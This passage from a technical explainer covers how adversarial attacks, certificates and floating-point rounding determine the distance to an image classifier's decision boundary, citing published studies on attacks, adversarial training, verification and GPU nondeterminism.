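That crossing is usually much further away than the nearest boundary point, because a line to another photograph rarely takes the shortest route to the boundary. The Boundary Attack finds a closer point by moving along the boundary. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and repeats two small steps: a random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original image the same, and a step towards the original. If the network still misclassifies the new image, the attack keeps it; otherwise, it tries again. The distance shrinks gradually over many repetitions.

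HopSkipJump needs less trial and error. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes it as a combination of binary search with an estimate of the gradient's direction. Each round has three steps:

1. At a boundary point, add many small random changes and record which of them give the wrong answer. Add up the changes that do and subtract the ones that don't. The sideways parts mostly cancel, which leaves an arrow pointing roughly straight across the boundary.
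2. Move along this arrow, further into the region with the wrong answer.
3. Use binary search between the new point and the original image to find another boundary point, which is usually closer than the last.

At the nearest boundary point, the arrow points directly away from the original image, so further rounds don't get any closer to it. This can also happen at other boundary points, so HopSkipJump can end at one that isn't the nearest.

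Estimating the gradient is easier if the network outputs its scores as well as its answers. In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) changed one pixel at a time by 0.001 and recorded how the scores changed. For an MNIST digit, this takes 785 runs of the network, one for the original and one for each pixel. Their attacks worked essentially as well with these estimates as with exact gradients.

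### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance, because the boundary is no further away than the change the attack made. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a given size flips the answer. A failed attack is not enough, because a better search might have succeeded. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.05 and a certificate covers every change up to 0.03, the distance is between 0.03 and 0.05.

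Attacks can only overestimate the distance, so the smallest successful change is always the most accurate estimate. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods on images fairly close to the boundary. One of them, DDN (decoupling direction and norm), searches on a sphere around the image, shrinking the sphere when the decision flips and enlarging it when it doesn't.

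| Method | Average L2 distance, MNIST | Average L2 distance, CIFAR-10 | Network evaluations per image, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search along the gradient's direction | 1.467 | 0.483 | 17 per class |
| DeepFool | 1.526 | 0.346 | 3 per class |
| DDN | 1.287 | 0.338 | 1,000 |
| Penalty method similar to Carlini-Wagner | 1.198 | 0.289 | 50,609 |
| Smallest result of the last three for each image | 1.172 | 0.283 | – |

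On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average distance was 22% above the best known value. The penalty method's was only 2% above it, but the method took far more computation. The best known value is the smallest of three upper bounds, so the table can't show how far any of the methods is from the true distance.

Exact distances to the boundary are hard to compute. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether any change within a given budget flips a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The proof turns any logical formula into a ReLU network whose answer flips only for inputs that make the formula true, so finding a flip amounts to finding such inputs. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks may be easier.

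Exact solvers work on small networks. Marro and Lombardi trained networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and computed exact L∞ distances for over 2,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then ran a pool of seven simple attacks, including DeepFool, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and random noise, and kept the smallest perturbation that changed each image's classification. The pool overestimated the distance by an average of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. With slower, more thorough settings, the figures were 4.09% and 2.21%, so the extra computation hardly helped.

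One could also largely correct for the overestimate, because a straight line relating the pool's distances to the exact ones explained about 99% of the variation. The exact calculations and test runs took about 45,000 hours of processor time, while the faster version of the pool took about eight hours on a single desktop computer.

This is good evidence that a varied pool of attacks comes close to the true distance in small networks, but weaker evidence for large ones. The CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly. The averages also leave out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver could not confirm an exact answer, and these may have been the harder cases.

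### Estimates with a provable error

Brau and colleagues offer a way to bound the distance from both sides without an exact solver. They follow the gradient's direction from the image to the first crossing and call the length of this path t. The true distance d can't be larger than t. They prove that if the image is close enough to the boundary, d can't be much smaller either:

t / ρ < d ≤ t,

where ρ is a number between about 1.41 and 2. A smaller ρ gives a tighter estimate but holds only closer to the boundary. For the value they recommend, 1.461, a path of length 0.1 means that the true distance is between 0.068 and 0.1.

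The proof relies on the gradient turning only slightly between the image and the boundary. How close the image must be for this to hold depends on how sharply the gradient can turn, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic network. Brau and colleagues estimated this distance from test images and got 0.59 for their MNIST network and 0.13 for their CIFAR-10 network. When tested with attacks, the MNIST estimate held, but the CIFAR-10 estimate had at least one exception, so although the theorem is exact, applying it to a real network depends on an estimate that can be wrong.

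CLEVER, a method from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates a lower bound on the distance to the boundary from the margin's steepest slope near the image. If the margin is 3 and its gradient's length never exceeds 300 in the surrounding region, the margin can't reach zero within a distance of 0.01. CLEVER samples gradients at random nearby points and extrapolates from them to the maximum length, so the result isn't guaranteed to be a true lower bound. The paper reports that the average L2 change found by the Carlini-Wagner attack was close to the CLEVER score, which suggests both were near the true distance.

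CLEVER needs many samples to estimate a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues allowed it only 20 gradient evaluations per class and found that its bound exceeded the smallest known distance for 32% to 67% of images, depending on the dataset. Their own bound did so for less than 1%. CLEVER normally uses 512,000 evaluations, so this comparison shows that it is unreliable with few evaluations, not how accurate it is in general.

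### Condition numbers

Numerical analysts, who study errors in calculation, measure a similar distance called the backward error. When a computer returns a slightly wrong result, the backward error is the size of the smallest input change that would have made that result exactly right. Beerens and Higham point out that an attacker faces a problem of the same form, which is to find the smallest input change that produces a chosen output.

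A condition number measures how strongly a calculation can magnify relative changes. For a network with logits F(x), Beerens and Higham use

condition number = ‖A‖ · ‖x‖ / ‖F(x)‖,

where A is the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change. If the condition number is 50, changing the image by 0.1% of its length can change the list of logits by up to about 5% of its length.

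Beerens and Higham calculated this condition number for 1,000 MNIST digits and compared it with the smallest successful attack on each. A higher condition number tended to go with a smaller attack, but the correlation was only −0.52 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). One reason may be that the formula measures the possible change relative to the size of all the logits together, whereas a flip depends on the decision margin, the gap between the top two logits.

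Beerens and Higham also tested attacks that change each pixel by a percentage of its value, so a digit's black background stays black and only its strokes change. A matching condition number correlated more weakly with the size of these attacks (−0.33 and −0.34). Beerens and Higham suggest this is because the attacks need larger changes, over which the linear approximation is less accurate. A condition number is therefore a rough indicator of sensitivity and a poor substitute for measuring the distance.

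### Gradients that mislead

Most of these methods rely on the gradient to find the boundary. If the gradient is close to zero or points the wrong way, the search may fail or take a longer path, making the boundary look further away than it is.

One common cause is softmax. Scaling up a linear classifier leaves its boundary in place, as in the two-pixel example, but it can reduce the computed gradient of the loss to zero. Suppose such a classifier has a margin of 300 and a gradient of length 30,000. The probability of the second class is then about 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero and the other to one. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero for every pixel, so FGSM doesn't move the image, although a change of just over 0.01 would flip the answer. DeepFool uses the logits, so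 it still finds the right distance, 300 / 30,000 = 0.01.

The distance formula goes wrong in the same way when applied to probabilities instead of logits. With a logit margin of 10 and a gradient of length 1,000, the true distance is again 0.01. But the gap between the two probabilities is almost 1, and its gradient has a length of only about 0.09, so the formula gives about 11.

Weak attacks once made a defence called defensive distillation look much stronger than it was. The defence trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of the first, dividing the logits by a constant during training. After training, the network runs without this division, so its logits are much larger. The defence reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the logits, succeeded on every image tested, showing that the boundary was still close to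 those images.

The effect also occurs in networks without such a defence. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a loss based on probabilities averaged about a millionth at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. Burfitt and colleagues observed that after very long training, the computed gradient was exactly zero at many points far from the boundary. They warn that this makes FGSM much less effective for measuring the boundary in those regions.

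Using logits solves the softmax problem, but a defence may still contain steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding the input or adding random noise. Attacks that don't use gradients provide a check in those cases. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* describes one such attack, Square Attack, as able to break defences that hide the gradient. If an attack of this kind finds a smaller change that flips the decision than the gradient-based attacks do, the gradients were misleading.

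### From single distances to curves

Researchers usually summarise a network's robustness as the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack at one standard budget, or maximum perturbation size. The most common tool for this is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that differ in method so that one may succeed where another fails. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for measuring each image's distance to the boundary instead. These distances can be used to plot the share of images still classified correctly at every budget.

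One approach combines several minimum-distance attacks and uses a selection procedure to decide how much computation each gets. One of the attacks adapts a form of PGD to search for the smallest change that flips the decision. It uses the linear estimate of the distance to set an initial limit on the perturbation's size, then lowers the limit after every flip and raises it after every failure.

Scionis and colleagues chose the combination using 17 networks trained to resist attacks, and tested it on 13 others. Under the L2 norm at the standard budgets, it flipped at least as many images as AutoAttack on all 13. For one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack missed flips for nearly 5% of the images. Under L∞ at the standard budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The combination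 uses only gradient-based attacks, so it isn't reliable for networks whose gradients are obscured.

The choice of budget affects which network appears most robust. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The choice of norm also affects the ranking. The network that ranked first under L∞ was in the bottom half under L2, L0 (which counts the changed values) and L1 (which adds up the sizes of the changes).

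Pixel norms make less sense when the inputs are physical measurements with different units and errors. *MiniFool* (2025) presents an attack for such data that divides each change by the measurement's uncertainty. A change of 0.2 counts as 2 if the uncertainty is 0.1, but as 0.2 if the uncertainty is 1. If the uncertainties are well known, the resulting distance shows whether ordinary measurement error could plausibly flip the network's decision.

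Curves of upper bounds can also save computation when comparing two networks. Further searching can only lower a curve, so if a quick attack already puts a new network's curve below an established network's, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting the new network without searching further. But the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it enough to reverse the order.

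## Why do identical computations give slightly different numbers?

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has to round the result of almost every calculation. Because of this rounding, the total of a list of numbers depends on the order in which they are added. Software and chips often add the same numbers in different orders, so two runs of the same computation can give slightly different results. Runs that carry out the same steps in the same order round in the same way and give the same result.

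### Floating-point numbers

Neural networks mostly calculate with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*). For example, 6.5 is +1.625 × 2², where the significand 1.625 holds the digits and the exponent 2 sets the scale.

The three common formats are FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and FP16 and BF16, which use 16 and so need half the memory. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of bits for each part of a number. The last two columns of the table follow from these bit counts and show the gap between neighbouring numbers, called a ULP (unit in the last place).

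| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Largest number | ULP between 1 and 2 | ULP between 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 0.00000048 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 0.0039 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 0.031 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but far fewer digits of precision. The gap between adjacent representable numbers, called the ULP (unit in the last place), doubles whenever the exponent rises by one, so large numbers are spaced further apart than small ones. In FP32, 1 and 1.0000001 are one ULP apart, and so are 10,000,000 and 10,000,001.

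In FP32, about 63,000 ULPs separate the photograph's logits of 4.13 for "cat" and 4.10 for "dog". In BF16, the logits round to 4.125 and 4.09375, which are adjacent values, so an error of one ULP can produce a tie.

### Why the order of addition matters

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in BF16 with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078, so anything between 1 and the halfway point, 1.0039, rounds down to 1.

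- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1: the small numbers add up to 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + (0.0027 + 1): the sum in brackets is 1.0027, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which also rounds down to 1.

In FP32, both orders give the same result, about 1.0043. But Yuan and colleagues also give an example, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose last bits depend on the order in both formats.

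The error can be as large as the answer when big numbers cancel. Badash and colleagues give an example in FP16, where representable numbers near 65,504 are 32 apart. Computing (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 gives 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) gives 0, because −65,504 + 1 rounds back to −65,504.

Adding more numbers makes more results possible. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their exact total is zero, but the additions produced 102 different totals, all tiny.

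### Where the order comes from

Every number in a layer's output is a weighted sum, often with thousands of terms. To compute many such sums quickly, a backend divides the matrices into blocks and spreads the work over many processor cores. With four products, one core working alone might compute

((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄,

while two cores that share the work would compute

(p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄).

Both are correct implementations of the same matrix product. Möller, Pirch and colleagues point out that BLAS, the standard interface for such libraries, doesn't prescribe an order, and its specification allows "any algorithm that produces results close enough to the usual algorithms". Developers therefore choose the block size to suit the processor's fast memory, and the kernel (the low-level routine that multiplies the blocks) to suit the processor's instructions.

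On graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks, the backend can choose among many kernels. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search picked the same settings on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape, because two candidates were almost equally fast.

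Attention also computes long sums, since it combines information from all the earlier positions in a text. With 1,000 earlier positions, one kernel may split the sum into four pieces of 250 positions, while another splits it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

Convolutions add another source of variation. A backend can turn a convolution into a matrix product or use a shortcut such as the Winograd method or the fast Fourier transform. These shortcuts first convert the image and the filter into other numbers, which introduces more rounding errors. So two convolution algorithms can differ in which numbers they add, as well as in the order in which they add them.

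### Tensor cores

Tensor cores are circuits in NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small blocks of matrices in a single instruction. Ordinary processor arithmetic follows the IEEE 754 standard, which fixes the result of each addition. Tensor cores don't follow it for the low-precision formats, because rounding after every addition would need more circuitry.

NVIDIA has published little about what they do instead, so researchers work it out by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found that a tensor core lines up several products with the largest one, cuts off any bits beyond a fixed width, and adds everything in one go. The number of products and the width depend on the GPU. For FP16 and BF16 inputs with FP32 results, they are:

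| GPU | Products added at once | Bits kept after the binary point |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |

These widths are enough to make the result differ between chips. Suppose the products are 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴. Their exact total is 1 + 2⁻²³, which FP32 can store. A V100 cuts off both small products and returns 1, while the newer GPUs return the exact total. If we replace the two small products with four products of 2⁻²⁵, the exact total stays the same, but the A100 also returns 1 and only the H100 and B200 return the exact total.

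Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, dispute earlier reports that tensor cores simply cut off excess bits during addition. However, two later groups built software simulators that cut off these bits, and both simulators matched real GPUs bit for bit. Badash and colleagues checked theirs on 100,000 random matrix products, and Khattak and Mikaitis refined theirs until random tests showed no mismatch.

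Tensor cores can also reduce the precision of a calculation that is nominally in FP32. Cooper and colleagues note that modern NVIDIA GPUs typically run FP32 matrix products in TF32, a format with the range of FP32 but only the 10 significand bits of FP16. Programmers can turn this off, but the setting in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, a separate programming language for GPUs. A run labelled "FP32" may therefore have much larger rounding errors than full FP32 arithmetic would produce.

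### A matrix whose norm should be 1

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, demonstrate the combined effect with a matrix of 100 rows and 100 columns in which every entry is 0.01. Its squared norm is the sum of all the squared entries, which is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. They computed it through a matrix product on two GPUs:

- The A100 returned 0.99999994, one ULP below 1.
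- The H100 returned 0.99999905, 16 ULPs below 1.

The A100's result is as accurate as FP32 allows. Binary numbers can't represent 0.01 exactly, and the nearest FP32 number is slightly too small. Squaring it and multiplying by 10,000 gives 0.99999996, for which the nearest FP32 number is 0.99999994. The remaining 15 ULPs of error on the H100 come from the calculation. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues attribute the difference to the kernels, which group the intermediate sums differently on the two GPUs.

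With TF32, the error would have been several hundred times that of the H100. Rounding 0.01 to the nearest TF32 number before squaring gives a total of about 1.0004.

### Causes in a complete network

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) traced these differences through complete image classifiers. They ran the same trained models on the same inputs on 75 platforms, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs, all using the same version of TensorFlow. For a single model and input, the platforms produced up to 26 different lists of output probabilities.

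On CPUs, the main cause was the width of the instructions that process several numbers at once. A processor that handles 16 numbers per instruction groups a sum differently from one that handles 8. The number of cores also mattered, as nine Intel and AMD processor designs produced five different outputs with two cores but only three with 16 or more. Each core's share of the work was then too small for the widest instructions, so processors that differed only in those instructions gave the same result.

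On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. In one comparison, two GPUs produced identical results for a network's first 16 convolutions, but their results diverged when one GPU switched to the Winograd method for the last three.

Deviations can shrink as well as grow from layer to layer. In one network, they appeared in the first convolution, but ReLU layers often reduced them because ReLU sets all negative numbers to zero, which removes any difference between them. In a later convolution, two groups of platforms that had differed produced identical results again.

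Converting the same network from FP32 to FP16 reduced the number of different outputs from nine to three, because the coarser format rounds nearby results to the same number. Any deviation that remains is at least one ULP, which is larger in FP16 than in FP32. Converting to 64-bit numbers also reduced the count, to four, because the extra digits left more room for small terms. The number of different outputs is therefore a poor guide to how large the differences are. In language models, Yuan and colleagues found that the top token's probability varied much more between set-ups in BF16 than in FP16 or FP32.

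### Repeated runs, batch sizes and machines

Repeating a run, changing the batch size and changing the machine have different effects, though people often describe all the resulting differences as randomness in the GPU.

Repeating a calculation on the same machine usually gives exactly the same bits. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. This is evidence against a common explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that results vary because the order of addition depends on which parallel threads finish first. Some kernels do work that way, but Thinking Machines points out that a language model normally doesn't use them when generating text.

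Outputs can vary between sessions even on the same GPU. Schlögl and colleagues used a version of TensorFlow that timed several convolution algorithms at the start of each session and kept the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change which one it chose. On one GPU, 33 sessions with the same model and input produced four different outputs. The variation disappeared once the researchers controlled for the choice of algorithm. They saw no variation between repeated runs on CPUs.

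Changing the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, can change the result for each input even on the same machine. In exact arithmetic, the other inputs in a batch would make no difference. But when a batch is too small to give every core its own sums to compute, the kernel may split each sum between several cores, which changes the order of the additions and can change the rounding. In a test by Thinking Machines, multiplying one row by a matrix gave different results depending on whether the row was alone or in a batch of 2,048. The largest difference was 1,669, but the test was extreme because individual terms were as large as a million and mostly cancelled.

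This explains why a language model on a public server can seem random even with greedy decoding. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. After Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, 1,000 responses to the same prompt were identical, whereas with the original kernels they had differed.

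Fixing the order for every batch size on one machine doesn't guarantee that another machine will produce the same numbers, because its kernels and tensor cores may differ. According to its documentation, PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical bits across platforms or software releases, and a CPU and a GPU can give different results for identical inputs. Cooper and colleagues tested seven matrix products in FP32 with NVIDIA's standard library. The A100 and L40S gave different results on all seven, the H100 and L40S on five, and the A100 and H100 on four. In each of these cases, at least 88% of the output numbers differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

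They then ran the same products with kernels that avoid tensor cores and fix the order of addition. All three GPUs produced identical bits for all seven products, which is strong evidence that tensor cores and differences in the order of addition caused the disagreements.

Splitting a model across several GPUs changes the order of addition again, because the GPUs have to combine their partial sums. Results can vary even on the same kind of chip. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues compared an ordinary A100 with one that software had partitioned into virtual GPUs. The two gave bit-identical results for one image classifier but not for every model.

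### One model, many functions

Training produces one set of weights, but the weights alone don't determine the exact logits. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues therefore describe a trained model as a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware. The same reasoning applies to batch sizes and software versions.

Each function in the family has its own decision boundary, and the distance formula roughly estimates the distance between two of these boundaries. If two machines compute margins that differ by 0.000003 near the boundary, and the gradient has length 3, the boundaries are about 0.000001 apart. The machines give different answers only for inputs that lie between the two boundaries.

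Ordinary images rarely fall into such a gap, and Schlögl and colleagues found that deviations seldom changed a label. In their conference slides, a network labels an image "shirt" with a probability of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. For another input, which a deliberate search had placed near the boundary, the label is "shirt" with a probability of 0.50000011 on the Intel processors, but "coat" on the AMD processor.

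## Can training or proof guarantee that small perturbations change nothing?

If the decision boundary were far from every ordinary input, neither an attacker nor a rounding error could flip an answer with a small change. Researchers try to push the boundary away by training networks on images altered to fool them, which helps but doesn't guarantee that small changes are harmless. They also try to prove, one input at a time, that no boundary lies within a given distance, but most of these proofs assume the network calculates with exact real numbers, while deployed networks round their results.

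### Robust accuracy

A network's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size in a stated norm.

As with the distance to the boundary, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound. The upper bound can be much too high if the attack is weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified 51.3% of images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

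### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each image. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, credit this formulation to Madry and colleagues. In symbols, it is

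minimise over weights w: average over images x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(w, x + δ) ].

Training alternates between the two parts. An attack, usually PGD, searches for the most damaging δ for the current weights, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. PGD only approximates the maximum, so even a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust on its training images.

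For a linear classifier the maximum has an exact solution. The worst change of L2 size ε lowers the margin by ε times the gradient's length, so training acts on

margin − ε · ‖gradient‖.

In the earlier example, the cats are at (1, 0) and the dogs at (−1, 0). Suppose the budget is 0.05. The score with weights 1 and 100 gives every cat a value of 1, but its gradient has length about 100, so the worst-case value is about 1 − 5 = −4. The score with weights 1 and 0 has a worst-case value of 0.95. Both classifiers score these points identically when they are unperturbed, so ordinary training favors neither, but adversarial training strongly favors the second, whose boundary is a hundred times further away. Paiton and colleagues measured a similar effect in deep networks, where adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it.

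### The price in accuracy and computation

Moving the boundary away from the inputs can mean giving up useful information. In the earlier example with two measurements, the most accurate classifier relies mainly on the second, whose averages for cats and dogs are 0.04 apart, and it is right 98.7% of the time. But a change of 0.05 is larger than that gap, and the worst such change reduces the classifier's accuracy to 1.3%. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is 84% accurate without an attack and 83% accurate with one. Adversarial training would produce a classifier close to this one, which is more robust but about 15 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed inputs.

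*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 adversarially trained models from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. The last column of the table compares the models with ordinarily trained networks of exactly the same design, where a published accuracy is available.

| Test set and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
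|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Attacks within that limit therefore still flip about a fifth of the answers that were right. The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

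That model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it suppresses small deviations from the average value that the training images produced there. An attack works by adding up many small deviations, and this step removes some of them. Blocking small variations can also leave an attack without a useful gradient. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including an attack that needs no gradients, and *RobustBench* also invites attacks tailored to a particular defence.

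More computation would probably not close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that CIFAR-10 robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation. In a small study with human participants, about 10% of the attacked images no longer matched their original label. Part of the remaining gap may therefore exist because the perturbation budget is large enough for an attacker to change what some images show.

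Adversarial training is also slow. Each PGD step needs a gradient, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so using ten PGD steps per update multiplies the total by roughly eleven. Training with the single-step FGSM attack is much faster but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a robust accuracy of 74.7% for FGSM training at 2/255. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 0% but clean accuracy was still 84.9%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

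### Exact and bounding verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget flips a network's answer for a given input. It is sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if it certifies every input that is safe.

Complete verifiers use the fact that a ReLU network becomes linear once we fix which ReLUs output zero. MIPVerify, one such verifier, assigns a yes-or-no variable to each ReLU that could output either zero or a positive value within the perturbation budget. A general-purpose optimisation program then searches for the smallest margin within that budget. If that margin is positive, the input is certified. If not, the search produces an input that flips the answer. The number of combinations can double with each added variable, so this is practical only for small networks.

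Bounding verifiers give up completeness for speed. The simplest kind replaces every number with an interval and calculates with the two ends. In the linear two-pixel example, an L∞ budget of 0.005 puts the first pixel between 0.495 and 0.505 and the second between 0.395 and 0.405. The margin must then lie between

1.8 × 0.495 + 2.4 × 0.395 − 1.83 = 0.009

and 0.051. Both ends are positive, so the answer can't flip. With a budget of 0.01 the lower end is −0.012, and there is no certificate.

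In deeper networks the intervals become too wide, because interval arithmetic treats each number as if it varied independently. Suppose one layer copies the first pixel twice and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.01 to 0.01. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used bounding methods, reduce this problem by expressing values as formulas in terms of the inputs and carrying those formulas from layer to layer. Some verifiers also split a hard case into smaller ones and bound each separately, which can make the verifiers complete.

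A third approach bounds the slope of the margin. A Lipschitz constant L is a number that this slope never exceeds, so an input is safe if its margin is larger than L · ε. This is the distance formula again, with a proven worst-case slope in place of the gradient at one point. One can calculate L from the most that each layer can stretch a vector. The check takes milliseconds, but L is often much larger than the slope near a real image, so researchers train networks to keep it small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 57.7% for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with 36.0% of the test images both correctly classified and certified at an L2 budget of 0.141.

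### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built around the network. To classify an image, it adds random noise to many copies, runs the network on each, and takes a vote. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If the network gives the winning class with probability p, the vote can't change within an L2 distance of

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

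where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

The formula can be derived from the case of a flat boundary. If the image is at distance d from the boundary, the noisy image stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), and solving for d gives the radius. The theorem, attributed to Cohen and colleagues in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022), is that no other shape of boundary gives a smaller radius for the same p. The certificate therefore requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings, which allowed smoothing to work on ImageNet when other certificates could not.

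Nobody knows p exactly, so one has to estimate it from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network answers "cat" for 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. A standard statistical bound allows for bad luck in the sampling by subtracting 0.0059 from the observed 0.99, which leaves p ≥ 0.984 with a failure probability of at most one in a thousand. Then

radius = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.984) ≈ 0.5 × 2.15 ≈ 1.07.

The vote stays "cat" for every change up to that length, including turning one pixel value from black to white. This certificate required 100,000 runs of the network, and it applies only to the vote, so it doesn't guarantee that the network's own decision stays the same.

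### Verified inputs that still flip

Rounding can undermine a certificate in two places: in the network's own calculation and in the verifier's. Jia and Rinard exploited the difference between the two. They trained networks adversarially on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 2/255. Then they looked for false certificates in three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
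2. Use the verifier to find the image within the budget that has the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, and keep those that lower the margin in the software that actually runs the network.

The third step works because such tiny changes make the logits fluctuate almost at random. Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the network and flipped the answer in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the flips, while an ordinary matrix product on the same GPU accounted for 8. In 18 cases, the network gave a different answer for the image from step 2 without further search.

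These starting images were darkened to put them at the edge of what the verifier would certify. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used unaltered test images in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. They first found an altered image that flipped the network's answer, then ran a verifier on the original with the budget set to exactly the distance between the two. For an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden units, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.8%.

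That percentage overstates the danger. Jin and colleagues chose each budget to lie right at a known flip, where even a tiny error can change the result. They also measured the distances in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so some successes may have occurred because the computer rounded a distance down. They repeated the test on linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, this time using a guaranteed upper limit on the distance, and the highest success rate among these classifiers fell from 23.2% to 0.16%.

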